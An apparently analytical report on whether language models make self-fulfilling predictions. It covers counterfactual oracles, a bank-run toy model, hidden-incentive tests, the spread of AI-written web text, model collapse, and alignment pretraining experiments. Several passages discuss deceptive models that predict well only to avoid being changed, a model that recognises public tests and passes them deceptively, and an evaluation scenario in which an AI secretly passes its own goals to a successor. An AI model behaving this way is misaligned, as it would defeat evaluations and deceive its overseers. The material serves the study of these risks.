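Even a model that ignores the effect of its own answer can end up predicting the fixed point if people also read other models' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that two AI developers, OpenAI and DeepMind, each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will read its own answer, but allows for people reading the other's. Suppose that two such oracles forecast the bank's risk and that depositors react to the average of the forecasts they see. With its own forecast hidden, each oracle predicts 0.05 plus 0.8 times the other's forecast. Both forecasts must then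 be 0.25, which is the fixed point. So the property that makes one counterfactual oracle safe does not make several of them safe, and several language models are already widely used.

Ignoring one's influence and predicting a world without it are also different things, although they usually coincide. Rubi and Johannes compare this to someone answering whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but people may choose their answer to impress their friends in the real one. In the same way, a system could forecast what would happen to the bank if nobody read the forecast, and still adjust the figure to influence real depositors. The hypothetical would make this harder to detect, because nobody can observe how a published forecast would have fared unpublished.

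### Which kind to expect

The corpus contains other people's influential forecasts, but not the model's own. For example, newspapers predicted that banks would fail, depositors read the predictions, and later editions reported queues of people withdrawing their money. A model that predicts those later editions well must have learned that a printed forecast of failure makes failure more likely. Hubinger and colleagues mention this as one reason a model might infer that its own predictions can affect outcomes, since the corpus has many examples of people allowing for how others will respond to their predictions.

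This weakens an otherwise good argument from simplicity. A model needs extra computation to predict the reaction to its own forecast, and that computation never lowers the loss in pretraining, so we would expect training not to produce it. But if the model already predicts reactions to everyone else's forecasts, applying the same computation to every forecast may be simpler than making an exception for its own.

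Rubi and Johannes make a narrower and stronger argument from simplicity. Suppose two forecasts of an event are both fixed points, one giving it a probability of 80% and the other 30%. A system that maximises its expected score picks 80%, because the outcome is then more certain. A system that only reports its estimates does not favour either forecast, so something else must determine which one it gives. Both systems have to estimate the probabilities, but only the score-maximiser needs a further step to decide what to report, and under a proper scoring rule that step does not improve the score in training. This gives us some reason to expect a pretrained model to report its estimates rather than maximise its score. In the bank example, it makes 0.014 the least likely of the five forecasts, but it does not help us choose among the other four.

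By default, a base model seems most likely to predict a document that resembles its training corpus, because this requires the least extrapolation. It was trained to continue documents, and a prompt is the beginning of one.

### Many models with the same training record

That judgement could still be wrong about a particular model, because the goal of training need not become the goal of the trained system. To compare the possibilities, Hubinger and colleagues ask what each kind of model treats as its "camera", meaning the process in the world whose output it predicts. For a language model, the real camera is the whole chain that runs from events through authors and websites to the program that collects the text. They consider five internal structures that could all predict the next token very well:

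- A predictor with a fixed, physical camera outputs what that particular process would record, for example the text on certain websites between 2015 and 2022.
- A general inductor weighs up every data stream that might have produced its input and predicts a mixture of them.
- A loss-minimising agent chooses the output with the lowest loss, on the assumption that it is still in training.
- An agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run may accept a bad prediction now in exchange for easier ones later.
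- A deceptive agent has some unrelated goal, and predicts well during training because poor predictions would lead training to alter it.

All five have the same loss during pretraining, but the bank forecast could separate some of them. The fixed camera gives whatever the websites would have shown. The loss-minimising agent assumes that the text is part of a finished training set, so it gives a similar answer and gains nothing by influencing the depositors. The long-run agent might publish whatever forecast leads people to ask it many easy questions. The deceptive agent's forecast depends on a goal nobody has observed.

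Hubinger and colleagues set aside several possible structures, such as a loose collection of heuristics, because they doubt that these could reach human-level performance. Of the rest, they think deception is less likely under a prediction goal than under most others. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text is in knowing about the world, which any competent model needs anyway, so the goal of predicting adds very little complexity. A goal such as satisfying human preferences is much more complex to specify, so a deceptive model with a simple unrelated goal would have a bigger advantage in simplicity over a model with that goal. The camera complicates this argument, because a predictor must somehow fix how its camera extends to new situations, whereas a deceptive agent can work out the most useful extension when it needs one. They conclude that researchers will have to look inside trained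 models to learn how they turn knowledge into predictions. This conclusion is fair, since the argument compares the complexity of programs that nobody has written.

A much shorter answer to the worry is careful credit assignment, which means controlling which outcomes adjust the weights. If nobody reads a prediction intended for training until its outcome is known, the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts disappears. This is right about incentives, and pretraining meets the requirement automatically.

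The rejoinder is right that a superintelligent model could deduce from first principles that self-fulfilling answers exist, even if it had seen none in training. A much weaker model could learn about them from Merton's essay. But knowing that an answer would fulfil itself is not a reason to give it. That knowledge affects the output only if the model is predicting the world in which people read the answer, and the corpus doesn't settle whether it is. The rejoinder therefore shows only that careful credit assignment does not guarantee safety.

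In the most elaborate version of the rejoinder, somebody gives the model some text to continue. The model considers the hypothesis that a hostile AI has taken over, studied the model's weights and filled the solar system with copies of one continuation, designed to turn any model that reads it into a hostile AI. Since these copies would outnumber all other continuations, the model outputs that one, reads its own output, turns hostile and carries out the takeover it predicted.

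Every step needs an assumption. The number of copies matters only to something like the general inductor, which counts any data stream that matches its input. Copies on Mars don't affect a predictor with a fixed camera, because no web crawler collected them. The hypothesis must also keep a substantial probability against all the mundane explanations of an ordinary piece of text, and a continuation with the required effect must exist. A common objection is that the scenario is far-fetched and that AI agents which openly pursue goals deserve more attention. This seems fair, but it does not refute the bank example, which assumes only that depositors read newspapers and that the model has learned that they do.

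### Predicting the future or writing about it today

A forecast dated next Friday poses a problem even before anyone reads it. The model has never seen text written after its corpus was completed, so it might treat the prompt as a real report from next week or as something written today that pretends to be from next week. Hubinger and colleagues see arguments for both readings. The corpus covers many years, so the model could plausibly extend it to later dates, and developers often train existing models further on newer text. But text that has a future date and is already available is usually fiction.

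Their best guess in early 2023 was that models of the time mostly wrote present-day text. GPT-3.5, the family of OpenAI models behind the first ChatGPT, tended to use "today" for the actual present even when told to write from a later date. They also showed a GPT-3.5 model excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. It often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022, even when the text contained no obvious clue to the year.

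But the pattern was erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It accepted a report of Democratic midterm gains dated to years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues hold their conclusion only weakly. They withdrew an example in which a future date had seemed to improve a model's answer, because further trials left them unsure the effect was real.

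This is weak evidence for the question. OpenAI had fine-tuned the models in these trials, so they were not base models, and judging whether an article is genuine is a different task from forecasting. The trials also don't show how current models, which are far more capable than GPT-3.5, would treat a future date.

Hubinger and colleagues see some advantage in a model that sticks to the present, because the future may contain powerful AI systems whose output it would be unwise to reproduce. For the bank, though, present-day text is no protection. Suppose the model treats the report as the opening of a financial thriller, a genre in which, say, 40% of banks collapse. The newspaper prints a risk of 40%, and the real failure rate rises to 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.37. Depositors react to the number, whatever process produced it. (Developers may be able to train models to make real forecasts, for example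 by presenting text in date order, and the section on bringing models closer to counterfactual predictors returns to this.)

### The predictor and the character

The thriller is one example of a general difference between a predictor and what it predicts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* raises another, in which a consequence-blind model predicts people who seek power. Suppose the prompt is the opening of a letter to depositors from an investor who has bet on the bank's collapse. The most likely continuation is alarming and persuasive, because such investors write that way. The model can write it without regard to its effects, just as it would write a recipe, but the depositors who receive the letter will still rush to withdraw their money.

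The character's aims can also stay consistent over a long text. Each sentence of the letter becomes part of the context for the next, so a plan announced in the first paragraph makes the matching steps more probable later. The result can look like a system working towards a goal over many steps, although each prediction is only a guess at the next word.

A prompt can bring back the self-fulfilling forecast even without a schemer. Suppose half of all forecasters announce that the bank will fail and the other half that it will survive. If nobody hears them, the forecasts of failure are right 5% of the time and the forecasts of survival 95% of the time. If people do hear them, an announcement of failure acts like a forecast of p = 1 and is right 85% of the time, while an announcement of survival is still right 95% of the time. Suppose the prompt is "Last week's forecast, which proved correct,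 was that the bank would". By Bayes' rule, a model that predicts documents perfectly gives "fail" a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 5% if nobody heard the forecasts, and 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95), or about 47%, if people did.

This calculation doesn't depend on the model preferring influence. The prompt specifies a forecast that came true, and self-fulfilling forecasts are common among those. A user who attributes the model's answer to a forecaster who is never wrong sets a similar condition, probably without meaning to.

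### Tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small environments to test which learning methods exploit their influence over their own data. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if the learning method would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed if it would. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the system is too weak or because other incentives dominate. The environments are small so that a revealed incentive is very easy to pursue, which makes failure to pursue it evidence that the incentive is hidden.

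In their test for supervised learning, a system predicts two numbers in each round. Both have an average of zero, so the best honest prediction is always zero for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the system predicted more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round, in which case the first is exactly zero. The system can therefore make the next round easier by making a slightly worse prediction now. If σ² is 1, for example, a system that always predicts zeros has an expected squared error of 2 per round, while one that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25. A system fails the test if it learns to lower its error this way.

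The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Constant defection earns −1/2 per round and constant cooperation earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the training to count only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. A system that learns to cooperate is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

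Ordinary learning methods, including plain gradient descent, passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues also added population-based training, a form of selection among models discussed under the first check. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, although the measure of success had not changed.

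They failed even when T was 1, meaning that selection was based on a single round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation between a learner's moves. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it benefits from the better conditions its earlier move created, and selection favours it. To separate this from the effect of a longer horizon, they tried another outer method that adds up the rewards over the whole interval. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the horizon was responsible.

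The most instructive failure involved no selection. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, settled into cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It gave future rewards no weight, so a developer who inspected only its stated objective would have called it short-sighted by design. If cooperation and defection were equally common as previous moves, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the method would learn to defect. But the learner mostly repeats its last move, so it usually receives −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and the two estimates can end up nearly equal.

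As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each one left the benefits of its moves to the next. This reduced cheating and cooperation almost to the level of the ordinary methods. With only ten learners and an interval of one step, though, cooperation still reached up to 20%.

A simulated news recommender was closer to real use. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users became less likely to return if the top article matched their interests poorly. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused extra shift only above 60% accuracy, so the effect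 was limited to fairly strong learners. Rotation did not work well here. The environment assumes that recommendations change people, so the experiment cannot show how much real ones do, but it does show that a change in the training method can increase the effect.

Plain gradient descent passed these tests even when an incentive was present, which is encouraging for language models because ordinary pretraining has no such incentive. But this evidence mainly supports the first check. The tests show what a learning method picks up from an environment it can influence, whereas the base model in this section has already finished learning, in an environment it could not influence.

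### Telling imitation from pursuit

Adapting these tests to a pretrained model requires a way to convey the goal. The easy way is to explain the dilemma in a prompt and see how the model plays. But if it cooperates with its future self, it may only be writing what a sensible person in its corpus would write, since people discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length and often recommend cooperation. The model might also play differently if the prompt were changed.

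The alternative is to fine-tune the model in the environment, using a method that rewards only the current round and with which ordinary learners pass the test. If the model kept cooperating even though this training rewarded defection, the cause would have to be something it acquired in pretraining, and that would be a reason not to release it until someone understood the cause. The cause could be benign, because a strong habit of imitating cooperative people could also survive a short fine-tuning run. A pass would not be conclusive either. The tests have been public since 2020 and are probably in many training corpora, so a capable, deceptive model might recognise them and defect as expected.

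Testers could reduce the role of imitation by making the test very different from anything in the corpus, for instance by setting it in an invented language. They would then have to show that the corpus contains nothing similar, which is difficult because nobody has read it.

Another design, based on the bank example, varies the character and the readership separately. One prompt might be an actuary's private file, another the same actuary's newspaper column, and others might come from a clerk or a child who doesn't think about readers. If the model only imitates, its forecast should move towards 0.25 in the column, because a good actuary allows for readers' reactions, and should not move for the clerk or the child. If it pursues accuracy in the real world, its forecast should move whenever the testers are actually going to publish it, whoever the character is. The testers would therefore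 have to publish some forecasts and withhold others, and let the model detect which ones would be published without saying so in the story.

Such a result would still cover only the situations the testers thought of. Neither the GPT-3.5 trials nor the tests of Krueger and colleagues come close to this design, and they do not show which forecast in the table a pretrained model would give.

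## Third check: how much of the corpus did language models shape?

No language model had shaped the corpus in the second check, which is unusual. Language models have almost certainly shaped any corpus of recent web text. They wrote some of the text, helped people write more of it, and gave people things to write about. In the bank example, the counterfactual forecast of 0.05 came from records of banks whose depositors had never seen a forecast. If the records also include banks whose depositors had read one, a model can fit them perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when nobody reads its answer.

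Model-influenced text gets into a corpus in four ways:

- *Copied output.* Someone publishes what a model wrote, with little or no change.
- *Edited text.* A person writes something and has a model correct, translate or polish it.
- *Reactions.* A person writes without a model's help about something that a model's output changed. A reporter's account of a queue outside a bank is a reaction if a chatbot's forecast sent the depositors there.
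- *Added synthetic text.* Developers have a model write text for training and put it into the corpus themselves.

Copied output and edited text leave traces in the wording, so these are the kinds that researchers have measured.

### Web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimate comes from a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose filtered text is used to pretrain many widely used models.

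They used detectors, programs that guess whether a model had a hand in a text, and a detector's raw count can mislead in both directions. Their main detector, Open Pangram, caught about 72% of the fully machine-written English texts in a standard test set. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published such text. If θ is the true share of model-influenced pages, then

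flagged share = 0.72 · θ + 0.045 · (1 − θ)

If the detector flagged 27% of pages, for instance, the true share would be (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues fit a more elaborate version of this correction, in which the false-alarm rate depends on a page's language, length and kind of site. They also use a second detector for English pages. Their 95% interval for the whole web is 22.9% to 24.4%.

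The real uncertainty is larger than that. The two detectors tend to miss the same texts, which biases the estimate downwards. Outside English, Open Pangram caught only 36% of the test set's machine-written texts, which models from around 2023 had written. The treatment of the early pages looks sound, though, because a stronger commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and main detector as Visokay and colleagues but got a much lower figure. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for text that the detector missed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Pew Research Center's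 published methodology for their study gives a false-alarm rate of around 1% on early pages. At that rate, the detector would have had to miss more than 70% of the model-influenced pages for both figures to be right. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which may explain some of the difference. Until someone reconciles the two results, the share for English pages could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

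Neither figure separates copied output from edited text. In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) come closer by classifying whole websites. Their program scores 15 pages of a site with Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. A simple classifier then classifies the site from the spread of scores. To test the program, they took sites archived in 2014 and had models write new pages for some and only polish the existing pages of 328 others. The program wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed about 2% of the machine-written ones. It flagged at most three of the polished sites as machine-written in any trial.

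Among English-language sites with enough prose to judge, the share written mostly by language models rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in early 2026. He, Govindan and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because the Binoculars detector misses text from the newest models.

The share is higher among new pages, which matter most to a developer who wants up-to-date text. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The firm Graphite found that 48% of new English-language articles were written mainly by models within two years of ChatGPT's release, and that the share has stayed near half since early 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). For the web as a whole, however, Visokay and colleagues find that the share's growth sped up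 from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. A constant share of new articles could keep raising the overall share as old pages disappear, but it would not easily make it rise faster. Perhaps the growth has moved to pages that Graphite does not count, such as shop and company pages.

The share of model-influenced text in a corpus depends on which pages its developers collected. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com pages but about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. They estimate 11.6% for the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% for the least connected sites. A developer who prefers well-connected and institutional sites would therefore collect much less model-influenced text than one who prefers recent commercial pages.

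### Scientific papers

In scientific papers, models seem to serve mainly as editors. Researchers estimate how common this is from words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve". Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, compared the share of texts that now contain such a word, q, with the share that the trend from 2018 to 2022 would predict, p. Even if every model-assisted text contained the word, the assisted share β would have to satisfy

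β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the earlier trend. If that trend would have continued without language models, at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts were model-assisted. Using many marker words together raises this lower bound, because nearly every assisted text contains at least one of them. In simulations where Holzwarth and colleagues knew the true share, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

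They applied it to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that a language model helped with at least some part of 77% of papers from 2025 and 89% of those from December of that year. For random 255-word passages from the December papers, the figures were 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) estimates from 207,111 papers that 54% of those from 2025 had such help. Only 0.81% of that year's papers disclose any, and those disclosures nearly always mention grammar, clarity or language editing. The estimate has a statistical error of eight percentage points either way. It also requires a counterfactual prediction of how often astronomers would use the words it relies on today if language models had never appeared. Nobody can observe that frequency any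 more, which makes the estimate much more uncertain. Saad and Ting tried three assumptions about it. One gives the 54% figure, and the other two raise it by as much as 26 points.

The same studies show some signs that people react to chatbots' style. Holzwarth and colleagues note that people may pick up the style or deliberately avoid it, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger. Saad and Ting find that the excess of marker words in assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026, as authors adapted. A writer who drops "delve" because it is associated with chatbots is still influenced by a model, but avoiding the word makes the text look more human when marker words are counted.

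Text that records the effects of a model's output is even harder to find, and no published percentage covers it. If a chatbot's forecast started a bank run and a journalist wrote about it, a perfect detector would correctly classify the report as human-written, even though the report describes an event the model's output caused. For predicting events, such a report matters more than an astronomy paper that a model polished, because the polishing didn't change the paper's measurements.

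Developers' records are the best source on synthetic text added to a corpus, since a survey of the public web cannot cover text that nobody published there. One documented case is TinyStories, a training set of 470 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) notes that even language models with fewer than 10 million weights can write coherent, simple English after pretraining on it. Such a model may predict its corpus very well, but because the corpus is entirely model-written, it has learned to predict how two OpenAI models write for children.

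### Whose influence is it?

A corpus full of model-written text does not by itself change the result of the first check. Write θ for the weights of the model in training and θ′ for those of an earlier model that shaped the corpus. The loss is then

L(θ) = Σ_z D_θ′(z) · ℓ(z; θ)

The distribution depends on θ′, which is fixed, and not on θ. The influence term is still zero, so the labels are still independent of the new model's outputs.

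*How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when language models have generated or influenced the training data, but it leaves the implications open. An obvious objection is that the model that wrote the text is distinct from the model trained on it, so predicting that text should be no different in principle from predicting text by a person, and no loop arises in either case.

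This objection is correct within a single training run, but a feedback loop can run through several models even if none of them trains on the effects of its own output. Suppose two companies take turns forecasting bank failures, and each trains its next model on the failures that followed the other's latest forecast. The forecasts climb towards the fixed point of 0.25, just as they did when one company retrained its own model.

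The loop requires each new model to answer similar questions for similar readers, so that reactions to the old forecasts are a fair guide to reactions to the new ones. If only a regulator sees the new model's forecasts, depositors cannot react to them, and the bank failures that the old forecasts caused make the new forecasts too high. Popular chatbots answer similar questions for a similar public, so the loop is a reasonable worry for them.

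Because the models are similar, a later model probably favours the same phrases as an earlier one. The corpus is therefore correlated with the new model's behaviour even though the new model did not cause it. This correlation adds nothing to the gradient, but the model might use it to draw conclusions about its own output (see the fourth check).

### A mixture of old and new records

Real corpora contain text from before language models as well as text from after them. Suppose that a share s of the bank records concerns banks whose depositors had read the previous model's forecast, p. The other records concern banks without any published forecast. The average failure rate in the corpus is then

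(1 − s) · 0.05 + s · (0.05 + 0.8p) = 0.05 + 0.8sp

Training fits the new forecast to this average. Repeated retraining settles where the new forecast equals the old one, at

p = 0.05 / (1 − 0.8s)

| Share of records that reflect the previous forecast | Forecast after repeated retraining | Failure rate once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.117 |
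| 0.9 | 0.179 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Old text greatly weakens the effect of people's reactions on the forecast. When half the corpus is old text, the forecast moves only a sixth of the way from 5% to 25%, to 8.3%. But 8.3% is neither the bank failure rate when nobody reads a forecast (5%) nor the rate when people read this one (11.7%).

In this formula, s is the share of records that describe events a forecast changed, whoever wrote them. It may include a journalist's own report of a bank run but not a machine-written recipe. The 24% from the web survey is therefore the wrong value for s.

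The formula also assumes that the model cannot tell the two kinds of record apart, which is doubtful. If the records carry dates, a capable model can learn one failure rate for 1932 and another for 2026. A prompt with today's date would then draw mainly on the recent records, and s would be close to 1 for that prompt even if recent records made up a tiny part of the corpus. The relevant share for a given question is therefore the share of similar text that reflects earlier forecasts. That share can be high for a topic people have been asking chatbots about for years, even if the share in the whole corpus is low.

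The remaining assumptions are that, from one release to the next, the reaction keeps the form 0.05 + 0.8p, the underlying failure rate stays at 5%, and s does not change. The last assumption fails if developers keep all their old data and add new records for each release, a case that matters below.

### Losing diversity

Most research on training with model-written text concerns a different harm, model collapse, in which models trained on their predecessors' output get worse with each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues credit the finding to a series of studies, including one by Shumailov and colleagues. Model collapse can happen even if no one reads the models' output.

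Suppose a corpus consists of 100 reports about banks, 5 of which describe a failure. A model learns this rate exactly and writes 100 new reports, which replace the old ones as the next model's corpus. The expected number of failures is still 5, but the actual number might be 3 or 8, and the next model learns that rate instead. If this process repeats, the number changes at random until it reaches 0 or 100. It then stays there, because a model trained only on reports about surviving banks writes only about surviving banks, and the same holds for failed banks. In this idealised case, the number ends at 0 with a probability of 95% and at 100 with a probability of 5%, so the average over many such series stays at 5 even though each series ends with only one kind of report.

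Gerstgrasser and colleagues noticed that the earlier studies mostly replaced the old data in this way, whereas developers are more likely to keep it. They trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, and used TinyStories as the training data for the first model in each series. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. In one arm of the experiment they replaced the previous dataset with the new one, and in the other they added the new one to all the earlier data. They then trained a freshly initialised model on the result.

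With replacement, the loss on held-out text rose from one generation to the next for every architecture and size. By the tenth generation, one model was writing sentences such as "It was other." With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. When the experimenters enlarged the replacement datasets to match the accumulated ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so dataset size explains only part of the difference.

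A simple linear model suggests why. When data accumulates, the i-th generation adds error proportional to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. If the datasets are just as large but contain only the latest model's output, the added error shrinks as 1/i, and the total grows without limit. If each generation's data replaces the last at constant size, every generation adds the same amount of error.

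Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates images of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces kept their main variations but lost details such as glasses. A model also wrote the original data in the language experiments, so these experiments test how faithful a model stays to an original corpus, whoever wrote it.

The web already shows some loss of diversity. Dolezal and colleagues found that pairs of websites were on average 33% more similar in meaning among AI-generated and AI-assisted sites than among the others. They found no significant evidence that writing styles on the web as a whole were converging. They leave open whether collapse happens only when models train on output from their own lineage, or whether a web with many different models would degrade too.

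Losing diversity and losing independence are separate problems, and the bank example shows that a remedy for one may not fix the other. Suppose the developers keep the original bank records and, after each release, add an equal number of records from banks whose depositors read the latest forecast. After ten rounds of retraining, the forecast is about 0.118, compared with 0.229 if each new set of records replaces the old. After a hundred rounds it is about 0.165. It still approaches 0.25, because the original records make up a shrinking share of the data. Keeping the old data prevents collapse in the linear model, but here it only slows the approach to the fixed point. Conversely, the 100 reports lost their variety without anyone reading a forecast.

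### When people choose what to keep

In the collapse experiments, chance alone determined which outputs the next model saw, whereas on the web people choose them. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset contains the ones users picked to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out the effect of such curation over many generations of models.

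Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model of generation t produces the output x, and let r(x) measure how much people like it. People look at several outputs and choose each with a probability proportional to e^r(x). The next model trains only on the chosen outputs. When people choose from a large number of candidates, the result approaches

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the outputs of generation t)

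Each round multiplies the odds of an output by its appeal. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common fine-tuning method that rewards outputs people like and penalises departures from the original model. The penalty has a weight of 1/t, so it weakens with each round. This happens even if no developer builds a reward model or computes a reward. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest appeal remain.

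Suppose 10% of a model's bank reports are alarming, and readers are twice as likely to republish an alarming report as a calm one. If each new model trains only on the previous model's republished reports, the alarming share rises to 18%, then 31%, and exceeds 99% after ten rounds. Each model fits its corpus accurately, and the gradient never includes a term for the reports' influence on readers. The selection happens between training runs, when people republish more of the alarming reports because of the effect those reports have on them.

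If half of each corpus consists of the original reports, the alarming share settles at 25% instead. This agrees with Ferbach and colleagues' proof that, with mixed data, the model stays within a bounded distance of where it started while the average appeal stays above its original level. They illustrate the results with simple artificial data and with CIFAR10, a collection of small images, where retraining amplified the biases of the selection rule. Developers curate in the same sense when they have a model write several versions of a synthetic text and keep the best by their own standard rather than the public's.

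Unselected copying has no such tendency. It can eliminate alarming reports or calm ones, but it does not favour either for its effect on readers. Reactions do bring effects into the corpus, and they can also select for them. Suppose newspapers write up only the forecasts that came true. A corpus of such write-ups would have the same bias as the prompt about a correct forecast in the second check, and nearly half of them would report forecasts of failure. A model trained on this corpus would learn that good forecasters often predict bank failures, but it could not learn that some of the forecasts had caused those failures.

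Ferbach and colleagues treat people's preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model that people use. The combined system can then settle in a different place, and the main risks are that preferences drift and diversity falls. Mixing in reference data stabilises the system, and the choice and weight of that data can steer where it settles. The experiments used image generators and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on news articles, so they are weak evidence of how fast this would happen on the web. But if readers of alarming bank reports come to expect alarm, the factor of two in the example will change, and earlier models will have partly shaped the taste by which people choose among a model's outputs.

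## Fourth check: does text about AI systems make the model predict itself?

Any large corpus contains text about AI systems, such as research papers, news reports, novels and chatbot transcripts. People wrote much of it, so it would matter even if no language model had shaped the corpus. This text becomes relevant when a prompt presents the writer of the next words as an AI. A model that continues an AI assistant's reply predicts how such a system behaves, and its prediction then becomes the behaviour of one such system, whereas a model that continues a banker's letter predicts somebody else.

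### A prediction that cannot be wrong

Suppose a depositor of the invented bank asks an AI assistant whether to take out her savings, and the assistant can reply only "withdraw" or "stay". If the exchange comes from the corpus, the reply already exists and the model can be wrong about it. If the depositor is asking now, there is no reply until the model produces one. Say the model gives "withdraw" a probability of p, and the program running it draws the reply according to the model's probabilities. The assistant then says "withdraw" at a rate of

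q(p) = p

In the earlier example, the failure rate after publication was 0.05 + 0.8p, and 0.25 was the only forecast that stayed accurate. Here the constant is zero and the strength of the reaction is 1, so every value of p is a fixed point. An assistant that always advises withdrawal predicts itself as accurately as one that never does. The expected log loss on the model's own reply is −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p). Pretraining never applies this loss, and even a predictor that minimized it would have no reason to prefer one piece of advice to the other, because the loss is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1.

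Erasure doesn't solve the problem. If a random draw hides the assistant's reply from the depositor, the reply can't affect whether she withdraws. But the model still wrote the reply, so its content still depends on the model. Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition requires the outcome to be the same whatever the prediction, which is impossible when the prediction is the outcome.

The question "What would happen if my output went unread?" therefore has no clear answer in this case. It could mean that the model's reply sits unread in a file, so any reply is correct. It could mean that another AI system replies instead, so the answer depends on which system. Or it could mean that a person replies, which contradicts the prompt. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* likewise finds it unclear what a model that predicts itself should output, and calls such predictions fundamentally not consequence-blind.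 That is slightly overstated, since a model could reply as the assistants in its corpus did and ignore the consequences.

But then the corpus determines which of the many accurate predictions comes true. If AI systems advise withdrawal in 45% of similar conversations in the corpus, a well-fitted model advises it 45% of the time. A corpus with different conversations would have produced a different assistant that predicted itself just as well.

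### Pretraining on different accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether this happens. They compared language models with 6.9 billion weights that differed mainly in what their corpora contained about AI. Each model first trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. It then went through midtraining, a shorter stage before fine-tuning, with 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. There were four main conditions:

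- *Unfiltered.* The corpus kept whatever the web contained about AI.
- *Filtered.* A list of blocked terms removed most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the experimenters replaced with repeats of the remaining documents.
- *Added misalignment.* They added synthetic documents to the unfiltered corpus, amounting to about 1% of it, in which AI systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them.
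- *Added alignment.* They added the same amount of text in which AI systems faced similar temptations and behaved well, often after considering the alternative.

To measure the effect, they used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question addresses the model as an AI, describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model chooses the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that vary the layout and the order of the options.

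Most of the questions (2,671) came from articles and podcasts. For each of these, the experimenters had models write thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the models wrote no documents for them. The experimenters also tried adding the synthetic text only at the end of training, in an extra run of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The last column of the table gives the scores after fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers.

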